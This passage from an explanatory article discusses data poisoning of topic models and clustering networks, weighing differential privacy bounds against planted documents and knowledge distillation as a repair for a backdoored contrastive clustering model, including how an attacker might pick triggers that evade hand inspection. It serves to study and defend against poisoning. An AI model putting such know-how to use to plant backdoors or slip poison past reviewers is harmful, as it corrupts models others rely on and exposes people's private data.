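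The "marijuana" attack altered 320 documents, far too many for this differential privacy guarantee to be meaningful. To limit the factor by which 320 altered records can change the probability of any output to 2.7, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.003, which requires much more noise. If a program publishes a topic's word counts, and each document can change only one count by one, differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ adds noise of about 10 to each count. A word planted 354 times would still have a count close to 354, as would the genuine word competing with it for tenth place. Noise large enough to hide the planted word would also hide the genuine one.

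Private versions of LDA already exist. In *Latent Dirichlet Allocation Model Training with Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2020) propose several algorithms based on Gibbs sampling. In *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling*, Manzanelli, Zhang and Vadhan (2024) show that an attacker can confidently identify documents LDA was trained on. They then develop a private method that also protects the choice of vocabulary, and report that it improves privacy with limited effects on usefulness.

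Both works address attackers who want to learn about the documents, not attackers who plant them. The bound still holds against a poisoner who knows exactly how the algorithm works, because it follows from the definition and doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. Whether the noise reduces poisoning by more than the bound guarantees remains untested.

The bound is far more useful against the attack that plants chats to reveal someone's illness, because that attack relies on one woman's chat changing the published summaries. If differential privacy protected each chat with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, adding hers could raise the probability of any summary by at most about 11%, no matter how many chats the attacker had planted around it. The attacker could still create a cluster, but could learn very little about her from it.

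### Repairing a poisoned network

A defender may be able to retrain a network that has already learned from poisoned images. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* tests a defence called knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is trained without poisoned images, and the student starts as the poisoned model. Both receive the same clean images, and training moves the student's cluster probabilities closer to the teacher's. The student also continues its normal contrastive training on these images, which no longer reinforces its recognition of the patches.

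The researchers trained the student for 50 rounds on images they had checked by hand, about 10% of the data. On ImageNet-10, distillation raised accuracy on patched images from 73.3% to 85.8%, recovering about four-fifths of the loss relative to a model that had never seen poison (89.0%). The researchers describe distillation as a mitigation, not a complete solution, and report no results for ImageNet-Dogs or STL-10, where the attack did much more damage.

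The defence needs a clean model and clean images, but no labels. For ImageNet-10, collecting 10% of the data as clean images means inspecting about 1,300 pictures. A defender who could train a good teacher on clean data could use the teacher itself and discard the poisoned model. Distillation makes more sense when the teacher is weaker than the poisoned model but hasn't learned its backdoor. The reported result doesn't isolate that case.

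The experiments didn't include an attacker who knew about the defence. Such an attacker might choose a trigger that a person checking the images would miss, which would let some poison into the clean set. The blended, warped and frequency-based triggers that were tested may be harder to see than a coloured patch, but they did much less damage even without a defence.
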